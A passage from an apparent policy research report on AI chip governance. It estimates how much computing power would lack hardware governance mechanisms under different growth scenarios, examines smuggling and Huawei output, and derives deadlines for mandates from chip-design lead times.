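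Those figures cover the cost of using a model, and training costs may fall at a different rate. Suppose the computing needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 falls threefold a year. After three years, a developer would need 1/27 as much, or about 8,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, which would cost about $47 million at October 2026 rents. The stock of old chips in the example would have shrunk from 20 million H100-equivalents to 18.8 million, but it could train about 2,400 such models in three months, up from about 90. If the computing needed only halved each year, the stock could train about 700.

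A cluster of 8,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts, about a hundredth of what the largest sites use. If a cluster that size could train a model like Grok 4, the eight sites that mattered at the end of 2025 would be a small part of the places where someone could do so, and inspectors would have to look much more widely. This seems the strongest reason to care about the amount of unmodified compute even when it is a tiny share of the total.

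The same methods would help developers with governed chips, who would presumably have much more capable models by then, including for defense. Some improvements may also work best on newer chips with more memory and faster links, in which case an old fleet would gain less than the calculation suggests. Old chips would still be a problem if an attacker with a 2025-level model could do serious harm, but they would be less worrying if defenders could cope with such models by 2028.

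### Whether the fleet can keep growing this fast

The table at the start of this section reaches 313 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That total requires enough electricity, memory and money, and the evidence from 2026 differs for each.

Electricity looks like the hardest input to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. An Nvidia B300 is rated at 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a data center needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Adding 293 million H100-equivalents of B300s would take about 320 gigawatts. All AI computing today uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that gain held for raw computing performance and every new chip were as efficient as Rubin, the 320 gigawatts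 would fall to about 60. Growth of 2.5-fold a year through 2028 therefore seems possible only if new chips deliver most of the efficiency gain Nvidia claims. Builders are still finding power for now. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

High-bandwidth memory is already scarce. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the logic die, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of logic dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain by May 2026. Even so, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. The chips sold in 2026 would have a combined computing power of 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole industry had sold by the end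 of 2025. The number of chips Nvidia sells would rise by only 31%, so most of the growth in computing power would have to come from more powerful chips.

Money may be the first of the three to slow growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch projected that capital spending at the five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, and Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. But a company can't increase spending by 70% a year for long once it has used up its own cash.

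Spending determines which row of the earlier table of shares applies. Growth in computing power sold is roughly growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in chips per dollar, which has been about 1.3-fold a year:

| Yearly change in spending on chips | Growth in computing power sold | Nearest row | Unmodified share after 3 years in that row | Share if sales slow down only when mechanisms arrive |
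|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 70%, as recently | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 6% | 8% |
| Up 15% | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 23% | 15% |
| Flat | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 37% | 18% |
| Down 23% | None | None | 50% | 25% |

All the shares assume a six-year service life. If growth has only just begun to slow, the last column fits better than the fourth, which assumes slow growth all along. The "no growth" row would apply only if spending fell by almost a quarter every year, because with flat spending, buyers would still get better chips for the same money.

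If growth slowed, old chips would make up a larger share of the stock, but a delay would add fewer unmodified chips. If spending went flat at the start of 2026 and governance mechanisms arrived three years later, about 103 million H100-equivalents would lack them, compared with 313 million under continued growth. Even if sales also stopped growing, the unmodified stock would almost quadruple in those three years.

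The unmodified share also depends on what causes a slowdown, because the cause affects how long owners keep old chips. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so computing power per watt rose by about a third. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and builders could add only a fixed amount of power each year, computing power sold would grow about 1.3-fold a year, again close to the 1.2-fold row. In that row, if operators short of power retired their chips after four years, unmodified chips would provide 19% of computing power after three years. If a memory shortage led owners to keep old chips for eight years, the share would be 45%.

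The 2.5-fold row looks reasonable for a mandate that takes effect by about the end of 2027, given Nvidia's expected 2026 output and the pace of construction. For later dates the 1.5-fold row is the safer assumption, because faster growth would soon require enormous spending. Epoch's researchers think that keeping frontier developers on their recent path would eventually require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

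### Chips that no mandate would reach

These figures all assume that every new chip carries a mechanism, and China is the main exception. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ten percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, enough for about nine training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days if the chips were all in one place.

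As far as outsiders can tell, they aren't. The largest Chinese site in Epoch's June data, Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and would need about five months for such a run. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

About a third of China's total AI compute probably arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It first added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of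 sellers in China by a typical seller's sales and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gave about 700,000.

Some of the same cases appear in both results, so they support each other less than they seem to. The first also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's researchers assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion. Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

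A mandate would affect future smuggled chips differently from those already in China. A new chip would arrive with the mechanism, so its owner would have to disable it or explain why the chip had stopped responding to location checks. The 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled in have no mechanism, and their owners will not volunteer to add one.

Huawei's production is also outside the rule, but it is small. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output is limited by its supply of memory. It has relied on smuggling and on a stockpile of Samsung memory, which Epoch expects it to use up in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced for it that year, its output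 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. At Nvidia's recent share of the market, Huawei would then account for 6 or 7% of world sales, compared with well under 1% without the smuggling.

The minimum share of compute that would permanently stay unmodified could therefore fall in the next few years, but the amount of computing power it represents would keep rising. The chips Huawei produces in 2026 could alone complete four training runs the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, if they performed as well as the conversion to H100-equivalents implies despite being weaker and having less mature software. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year to 2028, even 1% of it would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

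No start date for a mandate would change these numbers. Limits on memory exports and stricter enforcement against smugglers would affect Huawei's output more. Delay would add far more chips elsewhere. If the fleet were 50 million H100-equivalents and growing 8% a month, a one-month delay at the start of 2027 would add about 4 million without mechanisms, twice what China had at the end of 2025. But most of those would belong to a few large companies that inspectors can visit. A chip in an unknown building in China is a bigger problem for a verifier than one in an Amazon data center, so counting them equally overstates how much a delay would harm security.

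## How long chip design takes and what deadlines follow

Chips without governance mechanisms accumulate until chipmakers can ship new ones that have them. Published estimates of the lead time range from a few months for a firmware update to eight years for hardware that could withstand attacks by a state. Most of these estimates are rough judgments, and they cover different steps in development.

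### What the published estimates include

Firmware features are the quickest to add. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, guessed that a proof of concept for licensing firmware would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, both new chips and chips already sold could have it within a year. He expected the work to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because a license only has to count clock cycles, while those limits had to tell mining from other workloads. But he was working from public documents, and the actual effort depends on details that chipmakers keep private.

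The need for testing is a good reason not to plan on the shortest estimate. A chip that blocks downgrades to older firmware still accepts any signed version above its minimum. If the manufacturer signs a version with a serious flaw, owners who stay on that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

For new silicon, most people start from CNAS's estimate that hardening the security of AI chips would take 18 months to four years. That estimate assumes a committed effort by leading chip firms and excludes the time needed to deploy the new chips. Ansari, citing the full report, adds four years for sufficiently widespread deployment. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites the same report for an estimate of four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware, then adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centers. A planner who needs protection against a state should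 probably expect development to take at least as long as the upper end of CNAS's range.

Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. In a footnote, they note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but that some sources put a major architectural change at three years from design to rollout.

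Scher and Thiergart think a small secure processor fitted beside an existing chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. They think a new chip with better security would take at least two years, partly because rival states would have to be confident that nobody had hidden a back door in it. Such chips would then take over a year to make up most of the stock.

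For comparison, *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about specialized AI chips, gives about 18 months as a typical time to develop a chip without governance features.

| Estimate | What it covers | Development | Spread through the fleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | Licensing firmware | 3 to 6 months | Up to 6 months or so | 12 months at best |
| Petrie and Aarne | Firmware or added hardware from outside developers | 2 to 4 years, including deployment | Included | 2 to 4 years |
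| Scher and Thiergart | Secure processor added beside a chip | 1 to 2 years | 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with better security | At least 2 years | Over 1 year | Over 3 years |
| CNAS | Hardened security in new chips | 18 months to 4 years | Left out | |
| Ansari, citing CNAS | On-chip metering | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
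| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, citing CNAS | Tamper-proof hardware | 3 to 7 years, after subtracting a year for progress | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 12 years |
| *Defying Moore* | An ordinary chip | About 18 months | Left out | |

Some rows in the table are not independent of each other. Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the flexHEG estimates, and two other rows are interpretations of the CNAS report. Petrie also relies on that report in estimating that a hardware version of his licensing scheme would take two to four years. None of these people had a chipmaker's internal schedule to work from.

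Estimates of how long new chips take to spread depend on growth as much as on engineering. Petrie and Aarne took theirs from Epoch AI's chart of Nvidia's installed computing power by generation, and they warn that displacement would take longer if growth slowed. With 2.5-fold yearly growth and six-year service lives, older chips would make up about 8% of the fleet after 2.7 years and 2% after 3.9 years or Ansari's four. At 1.2-fold growth, they would still make up 22% after four years, and few people would then call the new chips sufficiently widespread. Anyone calculating a deadline should therefore use only the development column and work out the time for spread from their own growth assumption.

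All the estimates for new silicon start from the day engineers begin serious work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* adds about a year for governments to write a policy and tell chip companies what they need. That extra year seems reasonable, since apparently no flexHEG project was active in early 2026.

### Why a new chip takes years

Each stage of chip design fixes more of the final product. The 18 months in *Defying Moore* begin with the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between a chip's circuits in each clock cycle. They end with bring-up, when engineers test the first chips back from the factory. A company also has to choose the architecture before the RTL and increase production after bring-up. With those steps included, the 18 months are consistent with the three years that Petrie and Aarne cite for a major change at Nvidia.

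| Stage | What engineers do | What they can still add |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide what the chip computes and how data moves through it | Anything, including a guarantee processor that sees all the chip's data |
| RTL and verification | Describe the circuits in code and test them in simulation | Security blocks, meters and key storage, but moving a main data path means redoing earlier work |
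| Physical design | Place the circuits and wires so that signals arrive on time | Small self-contained blocks, with some risk of delay |
| Tape-out and manufacture | Make the masks, print and package the chips | Nothing in the silicon |
| Bring-up | Test the first chips and correct faults | Firmware, keys written into fuses, and small circuit changes if the chip needs new masks anyway |
| Production and use | Build servers and install them | Firmware and external devices |

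Petrie designed his off-switch to fit late in this sequence. Modern chips already contain many blocks of circuitry from outside companies, so adding one more kind is routine. Designers can also choose which essential logic each block controls, such as the switch that sends a data packet left or right depending on one digit of its address. This lets them put the blocks where signals have time to spare, which matters because a block on a critical path could delay signals past the end of the clock cycle and force the whole chip to run more slowly.

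Even so, Petrie accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate physical design, and that integrating them takes substantial work from the leading designers. The chip also needs a way to collect a random number from every block and deliver the licenses back. He suggests a small controller already on the chip could do this, since the blocks don't have to trust it.

Security audits lengthen the schedule. Before tape-out, auditors would have to examine the finished layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks. After manufacture, Petrie wants them to take apart and photograph a sample of chips, in case somebody altered the design at the factory. Correcting a problem found then would mean making the chips again. An ordinary chip doesn't need these audits, so its 18 months is close to a minimum for a chip with a serious governance mechanism.

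### Which generations are still open to change

Nvidia introduces a new data-center architecture about every one to two years, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* If each takes three years to design, Nvidia has up to three in progress at once. A new requirement therefore reaches designs at different stages, and the one closest to shipping is the hardest to change.

Chip companies announce some of their plans well in advance. In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028. In June 2025 AMD said its MI400 series would come in 2026 and its MI500 series in 2027. In September 2025 Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950 chips for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. Google gives less notice. It announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025 and made it available to customers late that year, so a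 regulator would have to ask Google what chips it is designing.

The general lead times give a rough idea of what each company could still change at the end of 2026:

| Chips due in | Examples | Probable stage at the end of 2026 | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin, MI400, Ascend 950 | Finished | Firmware and external devices |
| Late 2027 | Rubin Ultra, MI500, Ascend 960 | Late physical design, or past tape-out | Probably nothing in the silicon |
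| Late 2028 | Feynman, Ascend 970 | Architecture largely settled, RTL starting | Security blocks, meters and key storage |
| 2029 and later | No announced product | Early planning | Anything |

The stages are inferences, since none of the companies publishes its tape-out dates, and announced dates often slip. The late 2028 date for Nvidia's Feynman assumes a second-half release, like those of Rubin and Rubin Ultra. The companies may also be designing several versions of a chip, and could put a small block into one version sooner than the table suggests.

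A team that misses a tape-out by a month has to wait for the next chip generation or persuade its company to pay for a new set of masks, so a short delay can have the same effect as a much longer one. If a mechanism has to be in all new chips by mid-2028 to limit unmodified chips to 10% of computing power at the end of 2030, a one-year delay would raise that share to 26%, and a two-year delay would raise it to 65%. Both figures assume 2.5-fold annual growth.

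### Working backward from a target date

The formula for the share of older chips, solved for time, shows how long before the target date all new chips need the mechanism:

n = −ln(t + (1 − t) × G^(−L)) / ln G

Here t is the largest acceptable unmodified share, G is the yearly growth factor for computing power sold, and L is the service life. For a 10% target, 2.5-fold growth and six-year lives, G^(−L) is 0.0041, so the expression inside the logarithm is 0.1037 and n is 2.47 years. To meet the target by the end of 2030, all new chips would need the mechanism by July 2028. Subtracting the development time from that date gives the latest date to start work.

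The table uses one year and four years, the ends of Petrie and Aarne's range, and 18 months, the low end of CNAS's range. In the second row, sales grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.5-fold a year afterward. This slowdown fits the limits on power, memory and money better than constant growth.

| Yearly growth in sales | All new chips need the mechanism by | Start, if development takes 1 year | If 18 months | If 4 years |
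|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | July 2028 | July 2027 | January 2027 | July 2024 |
| 2.5-fold, then 1.5-fold from 2028 | August 2027 | August 2026 | February 2026 | August 2023 |
| 1.5-fold | October 2026 | October 2025 | April 2025 | October 2022 |
| 1.2-fold | End of 2025 | End of 2024 | Mid-2024 | End of 2021 |

At the end of 2026, only two of the twelve starting dates are still in the future, and both depend on sales growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030. That growth would produce a fleet of nearly 2 billion H100-equivalents, about a hundred times the 20 million at the end of 2025. In the second row's scenario, which seems the most realistic, new silicon alone can no longer meet the target, even if development takes only a year.

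Service life affects the date much more when growth is slow. With 2.5-fold growth (first row), changing the service life from four years to eight moves the July 2028 date by less than three months. With 1.2-fold growth (last row), the same change moves the date three years earlier, from July 2027 to July 2024. A government that expects a long slowdown therefore has the most reason to find out how long owners keep their chips.

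The 10% target is arbitrary. A 20% target would move the date in the first row to April 2029 and the date in the second to April 2028, about nine months later in each case. That is less than the gap between two product generations.

The deadline changes if the limit is on the amount of computing power without mechanisms instead of its share of the fleet. In the first row, 10% of the fleet at the end of 2030 would be about 195 million H100-equivalents, almost ten times the total companies had bought by the end of 2025. To have no more than 50 million H100-equivalents without mechanisms on that date, a government would need all new chips to include them from late February 2027. Only firmware could come close to meeting that deadline.

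By the same calculation, if stronger mechanisms became compulsory only at the end of 2030, the slowest schedule the Chip Security Act allows, the unmodified share would fall to 10% in mid-2033 at the earliest. The rule would cover only exported chips, so the actual share would probably stay higher.

### Gradual changeovers, missing companies and retrofits

The dates in the table assume that every company switches all its sales to chips with the mechanism on one day, which never happens. If a mechanism spread through new sales as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell generation did, the older chips sold during the changeover would have the same effect as a three-to-four-month delay. Another three months pass between a chip's delivery and its first use. Accounting for both delays moves the deadline from July 2028 to about the start of 2028, when the first chips with the mechanism would have to ship.

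A government could shorten the changeover by banning sales of older designs from a fixed date. But if the new chips were still scarce, the ban would cut the supply of computing power, and buyers would have a reason to stock up beforehand.

Companies that don't take part matter more. If every designer except Huawei took part and Huawei kept its 3% of sales, older chips from everyone else could make up only about 7% of the total, which would move the 2.5-fold deadline from July 2028 to March 2028. If AMD, which had another 5%, also stayed out, the deadline would be the start of 2027. AMD's participation would therefore add about 14 months, which is close to the whole development time in the most optimistic estimates. If companies with more than 10% of sales stayed out, no start date would be early enough.

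Upgrading older chips would extend the deadlines the most. If upgrades reached 60% of the older computing power, the first-row deadline would move to July 2029 and the second-row deadline to August 2028. A mechanism in chips due in late 2028 would then miss the second-row deadline by only a few months.

Retrofits also have a later deadline. They only have to be in place by the target date, whereas a mechanism in new chips has to arrive years earlier because older chips lose their share slowly. On Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to three years, a retrofit program that finished by the end of 2030 could start as late as the end of 2027. On the slower end of Petrie and Aarne's range, it would have to start by the end of 2026.

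The number of chips makes retrofitting difficult. In the first row, 60% of the chips in service in mid-2029 would be about 300 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the total stock at the end of 2025. A firmware update can reach that many chips if their makers cooperate and the hardware has the right security functions. Opening every server to add a device looks much less practical, and governments would probably have to limit it to the largest sites.

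The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that builders could, in principle, assemble from off-the-shelf parts, without new chips or specially designed devices. Inspectors would check the installation without examining the chips. The schedule would then depend mainly on physical access and guarding, which a government can arrange without waiting for a tape-out.

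Chips can be retrofitted only if someone can find them. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or infrastructure help for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. They also wanted the US government to track resales of H100s throughout 2025. These records get harder to reconstruct each time a chip changes hands, so a government that plans to rely on retrofits has to start keeping them long before the upgrades are ready.

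### What has to be settled early

The most urgent decisions are about hardware that firmware can't supply later, some of which is very small. On existing chips, Petrie's firmware scheme could run short of fuses for recording used licenses. The main version of his later off-switch needs no such record, because each license is issued in response to a fresh random number. A variant without random numbers would need about 2,000 write-once bits in each block to support one license a day for five years. If a scheme keeps a record and its designer reserves too little protected memory, a later government may have to rely on long licenses instead of short ones.

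A meter that the owner cannot alter also has to go into the RTL. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia made the counters for debugging and that software can reach them through the firmware. Petrie recommends a second meter for cross-checking, because an attacker would then have to falsify both consistently, and that meter has to go into the RTL too.

Decisions about cryptography are hard to postpone. Ansari notes that if researchers break an algorithm built into a chip's fixed circuits, the only remedy is to replace the hardware. Petrie proposes building in several kinds of security block, including some that could resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. This takes more design work at the start, but a chip that runs for six to eight years has a fair chance of still being in use when one of its algorithms is broken.

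A designer can postpone the choice of who signs the licenses, at some risk to security. Petrie prefers to wire the public key into the masks, so that nobody can set it wrongly afterward, but every chip from those masks then trusts the same key. Writing the key into one-time fuses after manufacture would give governments until the chips ship to choose the signer. It would also allow a different key for each batch, which Petrie recommends so that one stolen key doesn't expose every chip. However, it adds a factory step that somebody could get wrong or corrupt.

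Standards come next, because several companies have to design to them at once. CNAS recommended that NIST publish technical standards and reference designs, and that outside laboratories develop parts such as tamper-proof enclosures. Both can begin before any company commits to a chip design. Petrie and colleagues have also suggested building on open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that each company doesn't have to start from scratch. But a flaw in a shared design would affect every chip that uses it, so the companies would still need outsiders to try to break it before they use it.

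Prototypes are urgent for the same reason. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security of current AI chips, which would cost little and would not require new chips. Results in 2027 could still influence chips due in late 2028, but results a year later would mainly help the generation after that.

Mechanisms that depend on a different kind of chip have the longest lead time. Scher and Thiergart expect that accelerators that can run models but not practically train them would take at least two years to develop, and probably more. Such chips would then have to replace much of the existing stock before inspectors could rely on them. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the chips can be made inefficient enough at training to stop a determined state from using them for it. A government interested in such chips would need research results before it asked chipmakers for anything.

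Most rules for how chips may be used can be set after the chips ship. Petrie designed his licenses so that the firmware and hardware versions share one format and one approval process, and a later firmware update could add finer limits. A government could run that process on existing chips, find out what goes wrong, and keep using it when stronger chips arrive. It doesn't have to decide in 2026 how large a training run will need permission in 2030, but if it wants licenses to bind unwilling owners, it must decide to require them before the chips ship.

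rebuilding.tech's proposal for export controls shows how much the date in a rule can determine the mechanism. Its draft would require location checks from 60 days after publication, and from ten months it would also count functions that make a diverted chip less useful, such as a license the government can revoke. Ten months is two months shorter than Petrie's best case for firmware and far too short for new silicon. The proposal therefore does little to bring forward hardened chips by itself, although it offers companies larger exports if they build them.

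A rule would have to apply to a chip generation that designers haven't finished in order to influence the silicon. At the end of 2026, that means chips due in late 2028 for small additions, and chips due in 2029 or later for a guarantee processor in the main data path. A government could publish the required functions now, let companies choose the circuits, and approve each mechanism once for reuse in later chips. The proposal already includes a faster route for previously approved mechanisms.
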